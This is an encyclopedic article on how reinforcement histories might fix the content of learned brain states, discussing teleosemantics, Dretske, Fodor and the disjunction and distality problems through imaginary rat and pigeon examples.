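# The indeterminacy of content learned through reinforcement

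## How rewards could give a learned state its content

The indeterminacy of learned content is a problem in the philosophy of mind about brain states that come to represent something in the world because acting on them brought rewards. A rat that has learned to eat one kind of berry presumably has an inner state that occurs when it meets such a berry and causes it to eat. If that state represents anything, it is unclear whether it represents the berry's colour, smell or food value. All three were present each time the rat was rewarded, so it is hard to see how the rewards could have made the state represent one rather than the others.

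The *content* of a state is what it represents, and so the condition under which the state is correct. A belief that today is sunny is correct on sunny days and incorrect on others. *Misrepresentation* is the occurrence of a state when its content does not hold, as when someone has that belief on a grey day. Many philosophers regard the capacity for error as essential to representation, but the simplest account of content, on which a state represents whatever causes it, leaves no room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, whose belief that there is a cat nearby is usually caused by cats, but one day is caused by a small fox. On the simple account, the belief means "cat or small fox", so Joan has made no mistake.

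One well-developed remedy borrows the notion of *function* from biology. The function of a heart is to pump blood, although it also makes a thumping noise. On the usual account, the function of a trait or state is the effect for which some process selected or retained it. Efficient pumping helped ancestral animals leave more offspring, and the noise did not. Philosophers therefore say that there was selection *for* pumping, even though selection also kept noisy hearts. Because function in this sense depends on the past, a heart too deformed to pump still has the function of pumping and can therefore fail to perform it.

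*Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that extends this standard of failure from organs to representations. The philosopher David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) sets out the general pattern. A system called the consumer responds to a state R with some behaviour B, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve an end E. Let C be the condition that ensures that B brings about E. Then the system that produces R has the function of producing it when C obtains, and R represents C. Papineau's example is the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which look up on hearing one alarm call and run into the trees on hearing another. Looking up is the appropriate response to an eagle, so the first call means "eagle", even if the monkeys also give it for clouds and low-flying aircraft. They might do that most of the time, since looking up unnecessarily does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal. Those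 calls would still be false alarms, because the call has helped the monkeys only when there really was an eagle.

### Reinforcement as a kind of selection

If natural selection were the only source of functions, this account might explain how an owl represents a vole, but not how people represent traffic lights or microwave ovens. Recognizing those things did not help anyone's ancestors leave more offspring. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau (2019) address this problem of novel contents by arguing that learning by reward also confers functions, and does so within a single lifetime.

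The comparison between learning and evolution comes from psychology. B. F. Skinner studied operant conditioning, in which the events that follow a response make it more likely to recur, an effect usually called *reinforcement*. In *Selection by consequences*, Skinner (1984) called operant conditioning "a second kind of selection by consequences", the first being natural selection, which works through reproduction. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *A New Preface to Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, he describes a serious limitation of natural selection, which is that it prepares an organism only for "a future that resembles the selecting past". Conditioning partly makes up for this by letting an animal acquire behaviour suited to surroundings that are new to its species.

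Skinner was explaining behaviour, and philosophers took the further step of explaining content. Ruth Millikan held in 1984 that each new instance of a rewarded behaviour copies an earlier one, much as one stretch of DNA copies another, and that learned behaviour therefore acquires functions in the ordinary way. Papineau made a similar proposal about learning in the same decade, and Fred Dretske described conditioning as recruiting inner states to indicate things.

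Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, identifies three reasons why people tie functions to natural selection: selection separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait exists, and leaves room for malfunction. Learning by trial and error does as well on all three. Suppose an animal can run, jump or pull a lever, and gets a food pellet only for pulling. One correct explanation of why it later pulls the lever is that pulling brings food. An effect of the behaviour explains why the behaviour exists, just as warding off biting flies explains (if certain biologists are right) why zebras have stripes. Garson then drops Millikan's requirement of copying. A rewarded behaviour may not copy itself at all, and one disposition may simply last while its rivals fade. He thinks lasting is enough, provided that the item outlasts others in its population because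 of something it does.

Millikan's theory can also cover learned states through *derived* functions. The chameleon's camouflage mechanism evolved to match the animal's skin to its background, so a particular shade of yellow can have the function of hiding a chameleon today even if no ancestor ever wore that shade. An evolved learning mechanism might pass functions on to its products in the same way. Garson and Papineau accept this for classical conditioning, where a dog comes to expect food after a bell and no effect of the new connection helps to strengthen it. For learning by reward, they prefer to explain functions by selection, and they cite addiction as a reason. Certain drugs raise dopamine levels whether or not anything biologically rewarding has happened, and this strengthens the behaviour that led to the drug. It seems natural to say that such behaviour has the function of getting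 the drug, though nothing evolved for that purpose.

They add that this may not be worth disputing, since both accounts yield the same functions in ordinary cases. They are probably right when the question is *what* a learned state represents. However the function arises, something in the learner's own history has to make it concern these berries rather than those, and any ambiguity in that history will carry over into the content.

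### The rat and its two synapses

Garson and Papineau develop their proposal using a deliberately simplified, imaginary rat. The rat enters a new environment that contains two sorts of thing, edible red ones and inedible blue ones. One neuron, N1, tends to fire when the rat meets a red thing, and another, N2, when it meets a blue one. N1 connects to a target neuron, NT, through the synapse S1, and N2 connects to NT through the synapse S2. Whenever NT fires, the rat feeds.

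At first both routes lead to eating. The rat approaches a red thing, S1 becomes active, and the rat eats and gets food. It approaches a blue thing, S2 becomes active, and the rat tries to eat but gets nothing. Suppose that, as a result, the brain retains S1 and eliminates S2. S1 has then outlasted S2 because it caused successful feeding. So S1 has acquired the function of causing feeding through a few encounters in one rat's life.

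Real brains do not learn with two synapses, but the same reasoning is meant to apply to long pathways and to groups of synapses that the brain strengthens together. On a widely accepted hypothesis, dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal unexpected rewards with a burst of firing. How that burst strengthens behaviour is less clear. One plausible idea is that it acts as a global signal and reinforces only the synapses that took part in the rewarded behaviour, perhaps those that run from the prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens, where information about a stimulus can affect what the animal does. If so, something like the competition between S1 and S2 happens in conditioning, though the evidence makes this credible without showing it.

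Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, had already objected to the whole approach. She argues that selection needs items that reproduce and form lineages, and that anything less is mere sorting. Waves grind soft rocks to sand sooner than hard ones, but nobody thinks that the hardness of the surviving rocks is *for* anything. Garson and Papineau agree about the rocks, but they attribute the absence of function to a lack of competition. The rate at which one rock erodes makes no difference to its neighbours, whereas the success of one synapse harms the prospects of another, which makes synapses a population on which selection can act. Neural selection can also build on its earlier results. In zebrafish, an axon that wins a contest for sites in the visual part of the brain can put out new branches and make new connections. But Garson and Papineau have to rely mainly on competition, because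 they admit that some neural selection does not accumulate in this way, and they still want to find functions there. Kingsbury's objection hardly threatens the case of the rat, since she grants that operant conditioning "may well be" a selection process. Her target is the claim that human beliefs in general get their functions through selection, and she has good cases against it, such as a reader who learns from a page that Paris is the capital of France without ever entertaining a rival hypothesis.

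### "Edible" or "red"

Suppose, then, that S1 has its function. Its activation can now be a representation, and the question is what it represents.

According to the *consumer view*, the content of a state is the condition under which the behaviour it guides succeeds. S1 guides feeding, which succeeds when the rat swallows something nutritious, so the activation of S1 represents that something edible is there. Garson and Papineau call this the orthodox answer. According to the *producer view*, which Karen Neander developed, content depends on what selection favoured the state for responding to. The rat's visual system responds to colour but not to food value, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to food value. The activation of S1 therefore represents that something red is there.

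The two views disagree about which cases are errors. Suppose the rat finds a red plastic bead, S1 becomes active, and the rat bites but gets no food. On the consumer view, the rat has misrepresented the bead. On the producer view, it has correctly represented the bead as red and was just unlucky not to get food. Now suppose a stray discharge in N1 makes the rat eat a blue berry that, unusually, is edible. The state is then correct on the consumer view and an error on the producer view. Both sides accept that the rat's brain retained S1 because responding to red things got the rat fed, but they disagree over which part of that explanation determines the content.

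Garson and Papineau do not try to settle whether S1 represents "red" or "edible". They answer "edible" while "setting aside various 'content indeterminacy' worries", and they decline to choose between the consumer and producer versions of teleosemantics. They aimed to show that learning can produce contents new to the species, and either answer is enough for that. Near the end of the paper, though, they mention in passing "red edible thing now here" as an example of the kind of condition such simple states represent. This is a third candidate, and neither version, as they apply it to S1, gives that content. Choosing between "red" and "edible" requires an argument about what the reward depended on, which they do not offer.

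### Indeterminate content and unknown content

Despite a dispute of this kind, the rat's state may have a definite content that nobody knows. Content is *indeterminate* only when no fact settles which of several candidates is right.

An experimenter who arrives after the rat has finished learning may not know whether N1 fires at red things or at round ones, but she can find out by showing the rat a red cube. Now suppose she has a full description of the rat's brain and its complete *reinforcement history*, the sequence of situations, responses and rewards that shaped its present behaviour. If "red" and "edible" fit all of this equally well, and content depends on nothing else, then she has nothing left to find out and the content is indeterminate. A philosopher who thinks that some further fact bears on content will say that she still has more to find out.

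A theory can also leave the content open when the facts do not. Artiga (2020), in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, treats the indeterminacy problem as a defect of theories, which a theory has if it warrants several contents in cases where science and common sense warrant only one. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, thinks that in some simple cases the representation itself is indeterminate, much as some words are vague. His main case is the frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of them flies. Philosophers disagree about which content a successful theory should give the frog's state, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the state has no single content. That inference is open to doubt, because people disagree about plenty of questions that have answers. The two positions are fairly close, though, because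 if science and common sense do not warrant a single content for the frog or the rat, a theory that leaves the content open does not have the problem Artiga defines.

The consumer view and the producer view each choose between "red" and "edible", but there might be no fact about the rat that makes one of them the right view to apply. This is one of several ways in which the content of S1 could be indeterminate. The *disjunction problem* is the difficulty of saying why the activation of S1 means "red" rather than "red, or brown in dim light", if brown things in dim light sometimes activate it too. The *distality problem* is the difficulty of saying which link in the causal chain the activation of S1 represents, when the berry, the light coming off it and the pattern on the rat's retina all help to cause that activation. The *coextension problem* is the difficulty of saying which of several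 properties the state represents when they always occurred together, as being red, being edible and not being blue did in everything the rat had met.

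## The disjunction problem: errors made after learning

Learning seems to offer a way out of the disjunction problem. If the rat learned only from red things, perhaps those things fixed the content of S1's activation, so that a brown berry that later activates S1 in dim light causes an error. The best-known version of this idea is in Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981).

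### Dretske's learning period

Dretske begins with information, which he defines by probability. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) holds that a signal carries the information that a thing is F only if, given the signal, the probability that the thing is F is 1. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if its reading makes this certain, and the certainty must come from a lawful connection, not a coincidence. Information in this sense is never false, since no reading can carry the information that an empty tank has fuel. Beliefs can be false, so a belief must be more than a state that carries information.

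Dretske compares beliefs to the symbols on a map. A patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry the information that a place has water, and it still means water when a mapmaker mistakenly prints it over dry land. Learning gives brain states a similar role without any convention. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and gives feedback until a state in the child's brain responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child then sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered a state that learning shaped to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief.

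An imaginary pigeon shows how this would work with rewards. A trainer places small objects behind a window, one at a time. When the object is a grain of wheat, a peck at the window opens a food hopper. Eventually an inner state R occurs whenever wheat appears, and R makes the pigeon peck. Months later the trainer puts a yellow bead behind the window, R occurs, and the pigeon pecks. Dretske's argument that R misrepresents the bead would go as follows:

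1. During learning, conditions ensure that R occurs only when there is wheat behind the window, so R carries the information that wheat is there.
2. Learning under these conditions gives R the role of carrying that information.
3. This role fixes the content of R, and every later occurrence of R has the same content, whatever causes it.
4. After learning, things that are not wheat can cause R.
5. When they do, R has the content "wheat" although no wheat is there, so R misrepresents.

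The argument depends on a difference between the learning period and what comes after it. Without that difference, the bead would be one more cause of R, and there would be as much reason to include it in R's content as to include the wheat.

### Where does learning end?

Three years later, in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the proposal "ingenious but hopeless", partly because he thinks there is no principled boundary between learning and later use. He sees no moment at which people stop being trained to use a symbol and start using it "in earnest". An idealised boundary might help a little, but Fodor doubts that any could be rigorous enough to support the distinction between true and false.

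Defining the end of learning as the point at which the learner stops making mistakes raises two problems. Robert Cummins considers this definition in *Covariance III*, a chapter on Dretske, and points out that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If only flawless training counted as learning, there might be no learning at all. The definition also assumes that we already know which responses are mistakes.

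Reinforcement works the same way early and late, since a reward in the tenth month can strengthen the pigeon's pecking just as a reward in the first week does. A defender of Dretske could reply that the end of learning is a vague boundary but a real one, like the boundary between day and night. This reply would be good if the early pecks differed in kind from the late ones, as noon differs from midnight, but the same process produces both. The trainer might unplug the hopper and declare training over, but that seems to be a fact about the trainer's plans, and it is hard to see why the content of the pigeon's state should depend on it.

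A better reply drops the boundary between learning and what follows it. Each occurrence of R could take its content from the rewards that came before it, however many there were. The first bead peck then counts as an error if all the earlier rewards were for wheat, whether or not learning had finished. This departs from Dretske's text but keeps his idea that the past fixes a content that the present can fail to match. It also means content can change with each new reward.

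### States that nobody learned

Fodor also objects that the proposal covers only learned states. Like many psychologists, he thinks some of what a mind contains is innate, and on Dretske's account innate information could never be false. He adds that the proposal would create a basic divide between natural signs, such as smoke, and the states of minds. Dretske could accept that divide fairly easily, since he wants to explain why beliefs, unlike smoke, can be false.

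The gap matters less here than it did to Fodor, who wanted a theory of all mental content. An account of learned content can leave innate states to an evolutionary account, as teleosemantics does with the vervets' eagle call. But the gap still matters, because learned states are built out of unlearned ones. The rat's S1 is useful only because N1 already fires at red things, and if N1 fires by accident, the error begins there. A learning theory therefore depends on some account of unlearned states, though it doesn't have to supply that account itself.

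### What a bead would have done during training

Fodor regards these as minor difficulties. His main objection is that the proposal fails even if the pigeon makes no mistakes in training and learning ends at the blast of a whistle. Beads trigger R afterwards, which is what makes the later error possible, so a bead shown just before the whistle would presumably have triggered R too. Dretske cannot ignore this hypothetical case, because information as he defines it depends partly on what would have happened. In one of Dretske's own examples, which Fodor reports, a planet contains both water and another liquid that looks just like it. According to Dretske, someone who learned the word "water" from only one of them has a concept that covers both. By the same reasoning, training linked R to wheat-or-beads, so R means "wheat or bead" and is correct when a bead causes it, just as Joan's belief was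 correct on the simple causal account when a fox caused it.

Dretske could reply that beads were perhaps too remote a possibility to count in a training room that contained only wheat. He allows that we always measure information against a background of fixed conditions, and that some possibilities can be ignored. A voltmeter carries information about voltage even though its spring could, in some far-fetched sense, turn to putty. But Dretske admits that there is a "certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what to hold fixed. That may be tolerable when we are asking whether a person knows something, but it is more troubling when we are asking what a pigeon's state means, since its meaning would then depend on which possibilities we cared to consider.

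Another reply is that beads might trigger R only in conditions that never arose in training. Dretske's own remarks about learning suggest this, because he describes making sure that signals are strong enough. Suppose the pigeon can tell beads from wheat in good light and confuses them only at dusk. Then a bead shown during training, in good light, would not have triggered R. But Fodor can object that a bead shown at dusk during training would have. Even if R does mean "wheat" in good light, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a further objection of his, that R might mean "wheat or bead" in poor light. To answer it, Dretske needs a reason to think that R's content in good light is also its content in poor light. The reply also doesn't cover a pigeon that confuses beads with wheat even in good light.

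### The reply from feedback

Fodor suggests a more promising reply on Dretske's behalf. If a bead had appeared during training, it would have triggered R and the pigeon would have pecked, but the teacher would have corrected the pigeon. The teacher would not have corrected pecks at wheat, so R means "wheat".

Fodor rejects this for two reasons. It abandons the principle that the correlation between a state and the world determines what the state means, and it relies on the teacher's intention to reward only the right responses. An intention is itself a state with content, so a theory that appeals to one assumes part of what it is meant to explain.

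The complaint about intentions is much weaker for reinforcement than for teaching. The rat was corrected when it found no food in the blue things, without anyone intending it. Even in the pigeon's case, the trainer's intentions matter only because they affect when the hopper opens. A theory can specify which pecks brought food, and which others would have, without mentioning the trainer's reasons.

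Fodor's other complaint is correct, but anyone not committed to the 1981 theory can accept it. The difference between rewarded and unrewarded responses now fixes the content of R. This account is much closer to the consumer view than to a theory based on information. Dretske's learning period now matters only as the period in which the rewards occurred.

The reply still leaves some cases open, because it excludes beads only if there is a fact about whether pecking a bead would have brought food. In a field there usually is, since glass does not nourish birds. In the training room, though, the trainer may work the hopper by hand and may never have thought about beads. If nothing settles whether she would have opened it for a bead, the rewards do not settle whether R means "wheat" or "wheat or bead". The reply also counts as errors some responses that the pigeon could never learn to avoid.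 If the beads looked exactly like wheat, correction could not teach the pigeon to peck at one and not the other, yet its pecks at beads would still be mistakes. Supporters of the consumer view can accept this, but supporters of the producer view will not, because they tie content to differences the learner's senses can respond to.

In *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, Slater (1990) concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible. She seems right about the versions that rely on information alone, including his later (1986) argument from a learner's many sensory routes to the same thing. The feedback reply does allow for error, but by changing what determines the content.

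Fodor's own solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), does not appeal to learning. Shrews sometimes make people think "mouse", but only because mice do. If mice did not cause the thought, shrews would not cause it either, whereas someone could learn to recognise shrews and still think "mouse" at mice. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and he holds that a thought means the cause on which its other causes depend in this way. Cummins objects that shrews cause the thought by looking like mice. If that look stopped causing the thought, neither animal would cause it, and if mice changed their appearance instead, shrews would go on causing it. The asymmetry appears only if we imagine breaking the two connections in different ways. Cummins admits that he has no knock-down argument against doing so, but he thinks the result no longer explains anything. In any case, the theory concerns only the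 pigeon's present dispositions, so rewards matter to it only as the cause of those dispositions. It therefore cannot show how a history of rewards gives a state its content.

### Corrected errors and changed contents

The pigeon's trainer can stop giving rewards. Outside the laboratory, food continues to nourish an animal, and glass continues not to, for as long as the animal lives, so there is usually no later period in which it only applies what it has learned.

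If feedback continues after learning, a pigeon that pecks at a bead goes without food, so Dretske's defenders can appeal to an actual correction instead of speculating about what would have happened in training. But the correction comes after the peck. If it helps to fix what R meant at the time of the peck, then the content of a state depends on its future, and an animal that died before swallowing the bead would have had a state with a different content. If the correction is only evidence of what R already meant, then something earlier fixed the content, and the defenders must again appeal to past rewards and to what would have happened in training.

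Suppose the pigeon pecks at beads for a week, gets nothing, and stops. Perhaps R meant "wheat" all along and the pigeon has corrected an error. Or perhaps R used to mean "wheat or bead" and now means "wheat", so the pigeon made no mistakes, though it wasted some pecks. Both descriptions fit the same pecking. Dretske describes learning in both ways. The child who calls an airplane a bird has a false belief, but a child's concept of water may "be refined" over time to become more like an adult's. When a parent tells the first child that the thing is an airplane, it is unclear whether the parent has corrected a belief or refined a concept. On Dretske's account this depends on whether learning had ended, but if feedback continues throughout life, nothing determines when learning ends.

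A better approach is to let each occurrence take its content from earlier rewards. If every reward before that week was for wheat, and beads would have earned nothing, the pecks at beads were errors and the pigeon corrected them. If the hopper instead starts to open for beads as reliably as for wheat, the first bead peck is an error that happens to bring food. After several hundred rewarded bead pecks, it would be unreasonable to keep calling them errors, because those rewards now help keep the pigeon pecking. So the content has widened, but not at any particular peck. Some pecks in between will have indeterminate content, which seems harmless, since a concept that changes gradually should have a transitional period.

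It is less clear how much the distant past should count. If a thousand rewards for wheat are followed by a thousand for beads alone, the full record is evenly divided, although only the rewards for beads now maintain the pecking. If a state's function is the effect for which it was selected *or retained*, the recent rewards seem to matter more, since unrewarded pecking tends to die out. But that definition does not specify how recent a reward has to be to count.

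### Ninety-five grains and five beads

So far, all the rewards during training have been for wheat, but real training is less consistent. Suppose that 95 of the pigeon's pecks at wheat brought food, and so did five pecks at beads, perhaps because the hopper jammed open. Months later, the pigeon pecks at another bead.

If R occurred only on these 100 pecks, the probability of wheat given R was 0.95. Dretske requires a probability of 1, so R did not carry the information that wheat was there, only that wheat or a bead was there. R therefore means "wheat or bead", and the later peck is not a mistake. One bead in a million would have the same effect. Dretske might answer that a jammed hopper spoils the learning situation, but if every accident spoils it, there may be no learning situations, as Cummins worries.

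The obvious remedy is to require less than certainty. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes thinks that insisting on a probability of 1 was a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. With a threshold of 0.9, R would carry the information that wheat was there. Dretske has arguments against any such threshold, and one of them applies directly to the pigeon. Suppose that 95 of the 100 objects were wheat, 92 were small, and 88 were small grains of wheat. R would then carry the information that the object was wheat and the information that it was small, but not the information that it was small wheat. Dretske also argues that if we drew a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and six white ones, we could not know that it was red, and so would lack the information that it was. This second argument is less damaging, because a pigeon's state might mean "wheat"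 even if the pigeon could never *know* that wheat was there.

Lowering the threshold does not solve the disjunction problem. Fodor attributes to causal theories the principle that a state represents whatever it correlates with best, and the state still correlates better with "wheat or bead" (1) than with "wheat" (0.95).

The deeper problem is that these probabilities leave out the rewards. The example does not specify how many bead pecks went unrewarded. If the pigeon pecked at only five beads and all five brought food, then bead pecks were rewarded as reliably as wheat pecks. If it pecked at 50 beads and only five brought food, then bead pecks were rewarded one time in ten and wheat pecks every time. The second history is a much better reason to say that R means "wheat", yet the probability of wheat given R is lower there, at 95 out of 145, or about 0.66. A theory of content for reinforcement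 should take account of *contingency*, the way the chance of reward varies with what is present, but Dretske's measure does not.

On the producer view, the numbers matter less. If the pigeon's eyes respond to something that wheat and beads share, such as being small and yellow, then R means "small yellow thing". All 100 rewarded pecks were correct, and so was the later one. The view gives a definite answer, but only by denying that the pigeon was ever wrong about beads.

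On the consumer view, content depends on the conditions under which pecking succeeds, and in this case success can be understood in two ways. If success is getting food from the hopper, then "a peck will bring food now" was true on all 100 occasions. The five bead pecks were correct, and the later one is correct only if the hopper opens again. Garson and Papineau's treatment of addiction suggests this reading, because they count whatever actually strengthened the behaviour, however odd its source.

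Ruth Millikan's version of the consumer view can still distinguish wheat from beads. As Cummins explains it, the content of a state is the main condition that accounts for its success in the cases that explain why the state persists. Those cases need not be the most common ones, as the vervets' many false alarms show. To apply this to learning, we would ask what each group of rewards contributed. The pigeon would almost certainly have learned to peck without the five beads, but five stray rewards would probably not have been enough without the 95 grains. So wheat explains why R persists, and the five bead pecks were errors that happened to be rewarded.

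This seems the most sensible verdict on the example, though the count of 95 to five does not support it by itself. If each bead had brought 20 times as much food as each grain, the beads would have supplied slightly more food than the grain, 100 portions to 95, and might have sustained the pecking on their own. It would then be hard to call them accidents in the explanation of R. The case for "wheat" gets weaker as the beads' contribution grows, and there is no exact share at which the content becomes "wheat or bead".

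## The distality problem: which link in the causal chain is represented

Even if the rewards settle that the rat's state concerns berries and not beads, the berry affects the rat's brain only through a chain of causes. The berry reflects red light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image causes firing in the optic nerve and then in N1. N1 activates the synapse S1, S1 makes the target neuron NT fire, and the rat bites. The activation of S1 might represent the berry, but it might also represent the red light, the image or the firing of N1. Philosophers call the links near the berry *distal* and the links near the brain state *proximal*.

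The reinforcement history does not obviously favour any of these links. Whenever a bite at a red thing brought food, there had been a berry, red light, an image and a burst of firing in N1. The reward depended on the proximal links too, because the rat would not have bitten if the light had not reached its eye. The choice of link affects which cases are errors. When a coloured lamp produces the usual image and no berry is there, the state is incorrect if it represents a berry and correct if it represents the image.

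The distality problem, which some philosophers call the horizontal problem, is to explain why the state concerns the berry at all. Whether the state represents "red" or "edible" is a different question, which Garson calls the vertical problem in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*. People who disagree about that question usually agree that the state concerns the berry, but not about which property it attributes to the berry.

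### Why probability favours the nearest link

Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines theories on which a state's content depends only on probabilities connecting the state with its possible causes. It shows that if a state represents whatever it goes with most closely, the theory favors nearer causes, such as the image on the rat's retina, over the berry. In a causal chain, a nearer cause often *screens off* a farther one from their common effect, meaning that once we know whether the nearer cause occurred, learning whether the farther one occurred does not change the probability of the effect. If the usual image is on the rat's retina, S1 is just as likely to become active whether a berry or a lamp produced the image.

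The following invented figures cover 200 moments in the rat's life.

| Berry present | Usual image on the retina | Moments | Moments with S1 active | Chance that S1 is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90 | 81 | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| No | No | 90 | 9 | 0.1 |

The last column depends only on the image. S1 is active in 90 of the 100 moments with the image, but in only 82 of the 100 moments with a berry, because a berry does not always produce the image.

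Other figures would not help the berry. The chance that S1 is active given a berry is an average of its chance with the image and its chance without the image, weighted by how often a berry produces the image:

Pr(S1 | berry) = Pr(S1 | image) × Pr(image | berry) + Pr(S1 | no image) × Pr(no image | berry)

Here that average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An average cannot be higher than the highest figure in it, so if the image raises the chance that S1 is active, the berry cannot raise it more than the image does. By the same reasoning, the firing of N1 raises it at least as much as the image does.

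Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, call this the wrong distality attribution problem. One of their examples is the fusiform face area, a brain area that most researchers think represents faces. Cells in the thalamus, at an earlier stage of vision, also become active whenever a face is in front of the subject. If a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly, activity in the face area probably represents activity in those cells.

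A theory can also reverse the probability and identify a state's content with the condition that is most likely given the state. Such a theory can favor the berry over either image. Suppose S1 is active 100 times, 50 times after a large image of the kind that a nearby berry produces and 50 times after a small image of the kind that a distant berry produces. A berry is present on 90 of these occasions, and something else produces the image on the other ten. Given that S1 is active, the probability of a berry is 0.9 and the probability of each image is only 0.5. But the probability of "large image or small image" is 1, so the theory selects this disjunction of proximal conditions over the berry, as it did with "wheat or bead" for the pigeon.

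Roche and Sober find this pattern across seven basic theories and 240 combinations of them. Some handle disjunction and others handle distality, but none handles both. A theory passes their test if even one possible set of probabilities yields the right answer, so failing counts against it much more than passing counts in its favor.

### Several senses and new signs

Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) adds function to information, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He sees that this alone does not solve the distality problem, and gives the example of ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. This looks like an error if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free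 conditions, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured magnets that indicated oxygen-free conditions by indicating the field's direction, so both descriptions seem right. Dretske concedes that a creature this simple has no clear capacity to misrepresent.

An animal with several senses is in a better position. Suppose a third neuron responds to the smell of berries and also connects to NT, so that NT fires when the rat sees a berry in daylight or smells one in the dark. The firing of NT does not indicate the red image, because it often occurs without that image, and it does not indicate the smell for the same reason. It does indicate the berry, which is there in both cases. (This argument gives no distal content to the activation of S1, which lies on the visual route alone and always follows the firing of N1.)

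The obvious rival to the berry as NT's content is "red image or berry smell". Dretske replies that some animals can learn new signs. The rat might learn to recognise berries by their feel against its whiskers, and later by the rustle of a particular bush, and these signs would then make NT fire too. Over the rat's life, the firing of NT indicates berries throughout, but it doesn't indicate any fixed list of proximal conditions. If the state has a single, constant content, that content must be the berry.

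Barry Loewer disputed Dretske's solution in *From Information to Intentionality* (1987), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes it as controversial. One objection is that at any given time the rat has learned a definite set of signs, so perhaps the firing of NT means "one of these signs is present", and its content changes whenever the rat learns another. Dretske's argument excludes this only if the content stays the same as the rat learns new signs. That assumption needs a defence, since the content of the pigeon's state could change when the hopper began to open for beads.

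Garson defends Dretske by arguing that content follows function. The mechanism found throughout the species has the function of producing the state in response to whatever stimuli the animal comes to associate with it, and no such mechanism has the function of producing it in response to one particular list of stimuli. This is a good reply if all the relevant functions come from evolution, but it is less convincing for learning by reward, because Garson and Papineau hold that reward can give a synapse a new function within one rat's life. When food strengthens the route from a certain smell to NT, that route seems to acquire the function of making the rat feed in response to that smell. The individual rat would then have functions tied to each sign on its list, even if no mechanism found throughout its species does.

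The description "a stimulus that the rat has linked to this state" also covers the list, and it does not change as the list grows. But the state would then be correct whenever a learned sign caused it, even a misleading one, so almost no error would be possible. Dretske's defenders can reject this content for that reason, but they would be relying on the requirement that a theory allow for error, not deriving it.

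Slater thinks Dretske shows at best that misrepresentation is logically possible, when he needs to show that the laws of nature allow it. One way to develop this complaint is to ask whether the list of stimuli that a rat could link to NT is really open. A rat has limited senses and a short life, so the list may be enormous but closed. A defender can answer that such a list would include nearly any smell or sound, since the rat could learn to treat nearly any of them as a sign of food. "One of the stimuli that I could learn" would therefore be true at almost every moment and would not help to explain why the rat bites when it does. The signs that the rat actually learns are a much smaller group, and what they have in common is that they went with berries.

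The last answer makes the proximal list look arbitrary, but it does not quite rule out the content "a sign of a berry is present". That content differs from "a berry is present" when, for example, a smell lingers after another rat has eaten the berry. Convergence and learning explain why the content should not include any particular smell, but not why the state is wrong when the lingering smell triggers it.

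### The direction of causation and perceptual constancy

Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* explains that Neander, who holds a producer view, accepts that the visual system has the function of responding to the light as well as to the object, because it responds to the object by responding to the light. On her account, a nearer link in the causal chain carries information about a farther one but not the reverse, and when two candidates stand in this relation, the state represents the farther one. The retinal image carries information about the red thing and not the reverse, so the rat's state represents the red thing. The figures in the table don't count against this rule, because it depends on which link causes which, not on how closely the state correlates with each.

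Schulte objects that the rule can go too far back along the causal chain. He imagines an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads snap only at the red insects, and they evolved to do so because they need potassium. Redness carries information about potassium, so Neander's rule gives the toad's state the content "potassium-rich". But Neander holds that perception represents surface properties such as colour and shape, not hidden ones. A similar problem could arise with the rat. If ripening turns the berries red, the rule seems to take us from redness to ripeness, and it is not obvious why it should stop there, since the sun ripened the berry.

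Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, keeps the producer view but replaces the rule. His solution relies on *perceptual constancy*, the ability to respond to a stable feature of an object even as the stimulation it causes changes. An object one centimetre high takes up about 2 degrees of a toad's visual field when far away and 32 degrees when very close, and the same cells in the toad's midbrain respond in both cases. An object of that size is present whenever these cells respond normally, but no single retinal pattern is, so the cells represent the object.

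A disjunction of all the retinal patterns is still present every time, so Schulte adds that a state represents its most *natural* (least disjunctive) normal cause and, if several causes are equally natural, the most immediate of them. This gives "red" and not "potassium-rich" for the toad, and it would also keep the rat's state from representing the sun.

Garson makes three criticisms of Schulte's account. First, Schulte's argument from constancy is Dretske's argument from many routes, restricted without good reason to routes within a single sense. Second, the naturalness condition gives the right answer but has no deeper justification. Third, the immediacy condition addresses the vertical problem rather than the distality problem, since redness and potassium are both properties of the insect. Garson seems right about the insect, but the sun is a different object from the berry, so some cases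 of going too far belong to the distality problem. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, rejects the criticisms and argues that Dretske's solution has an empirical problem and a problem about changing response functions. Changing functions are a real concern in learning by reward, because each newly rewarded sign may give the animal a new function.

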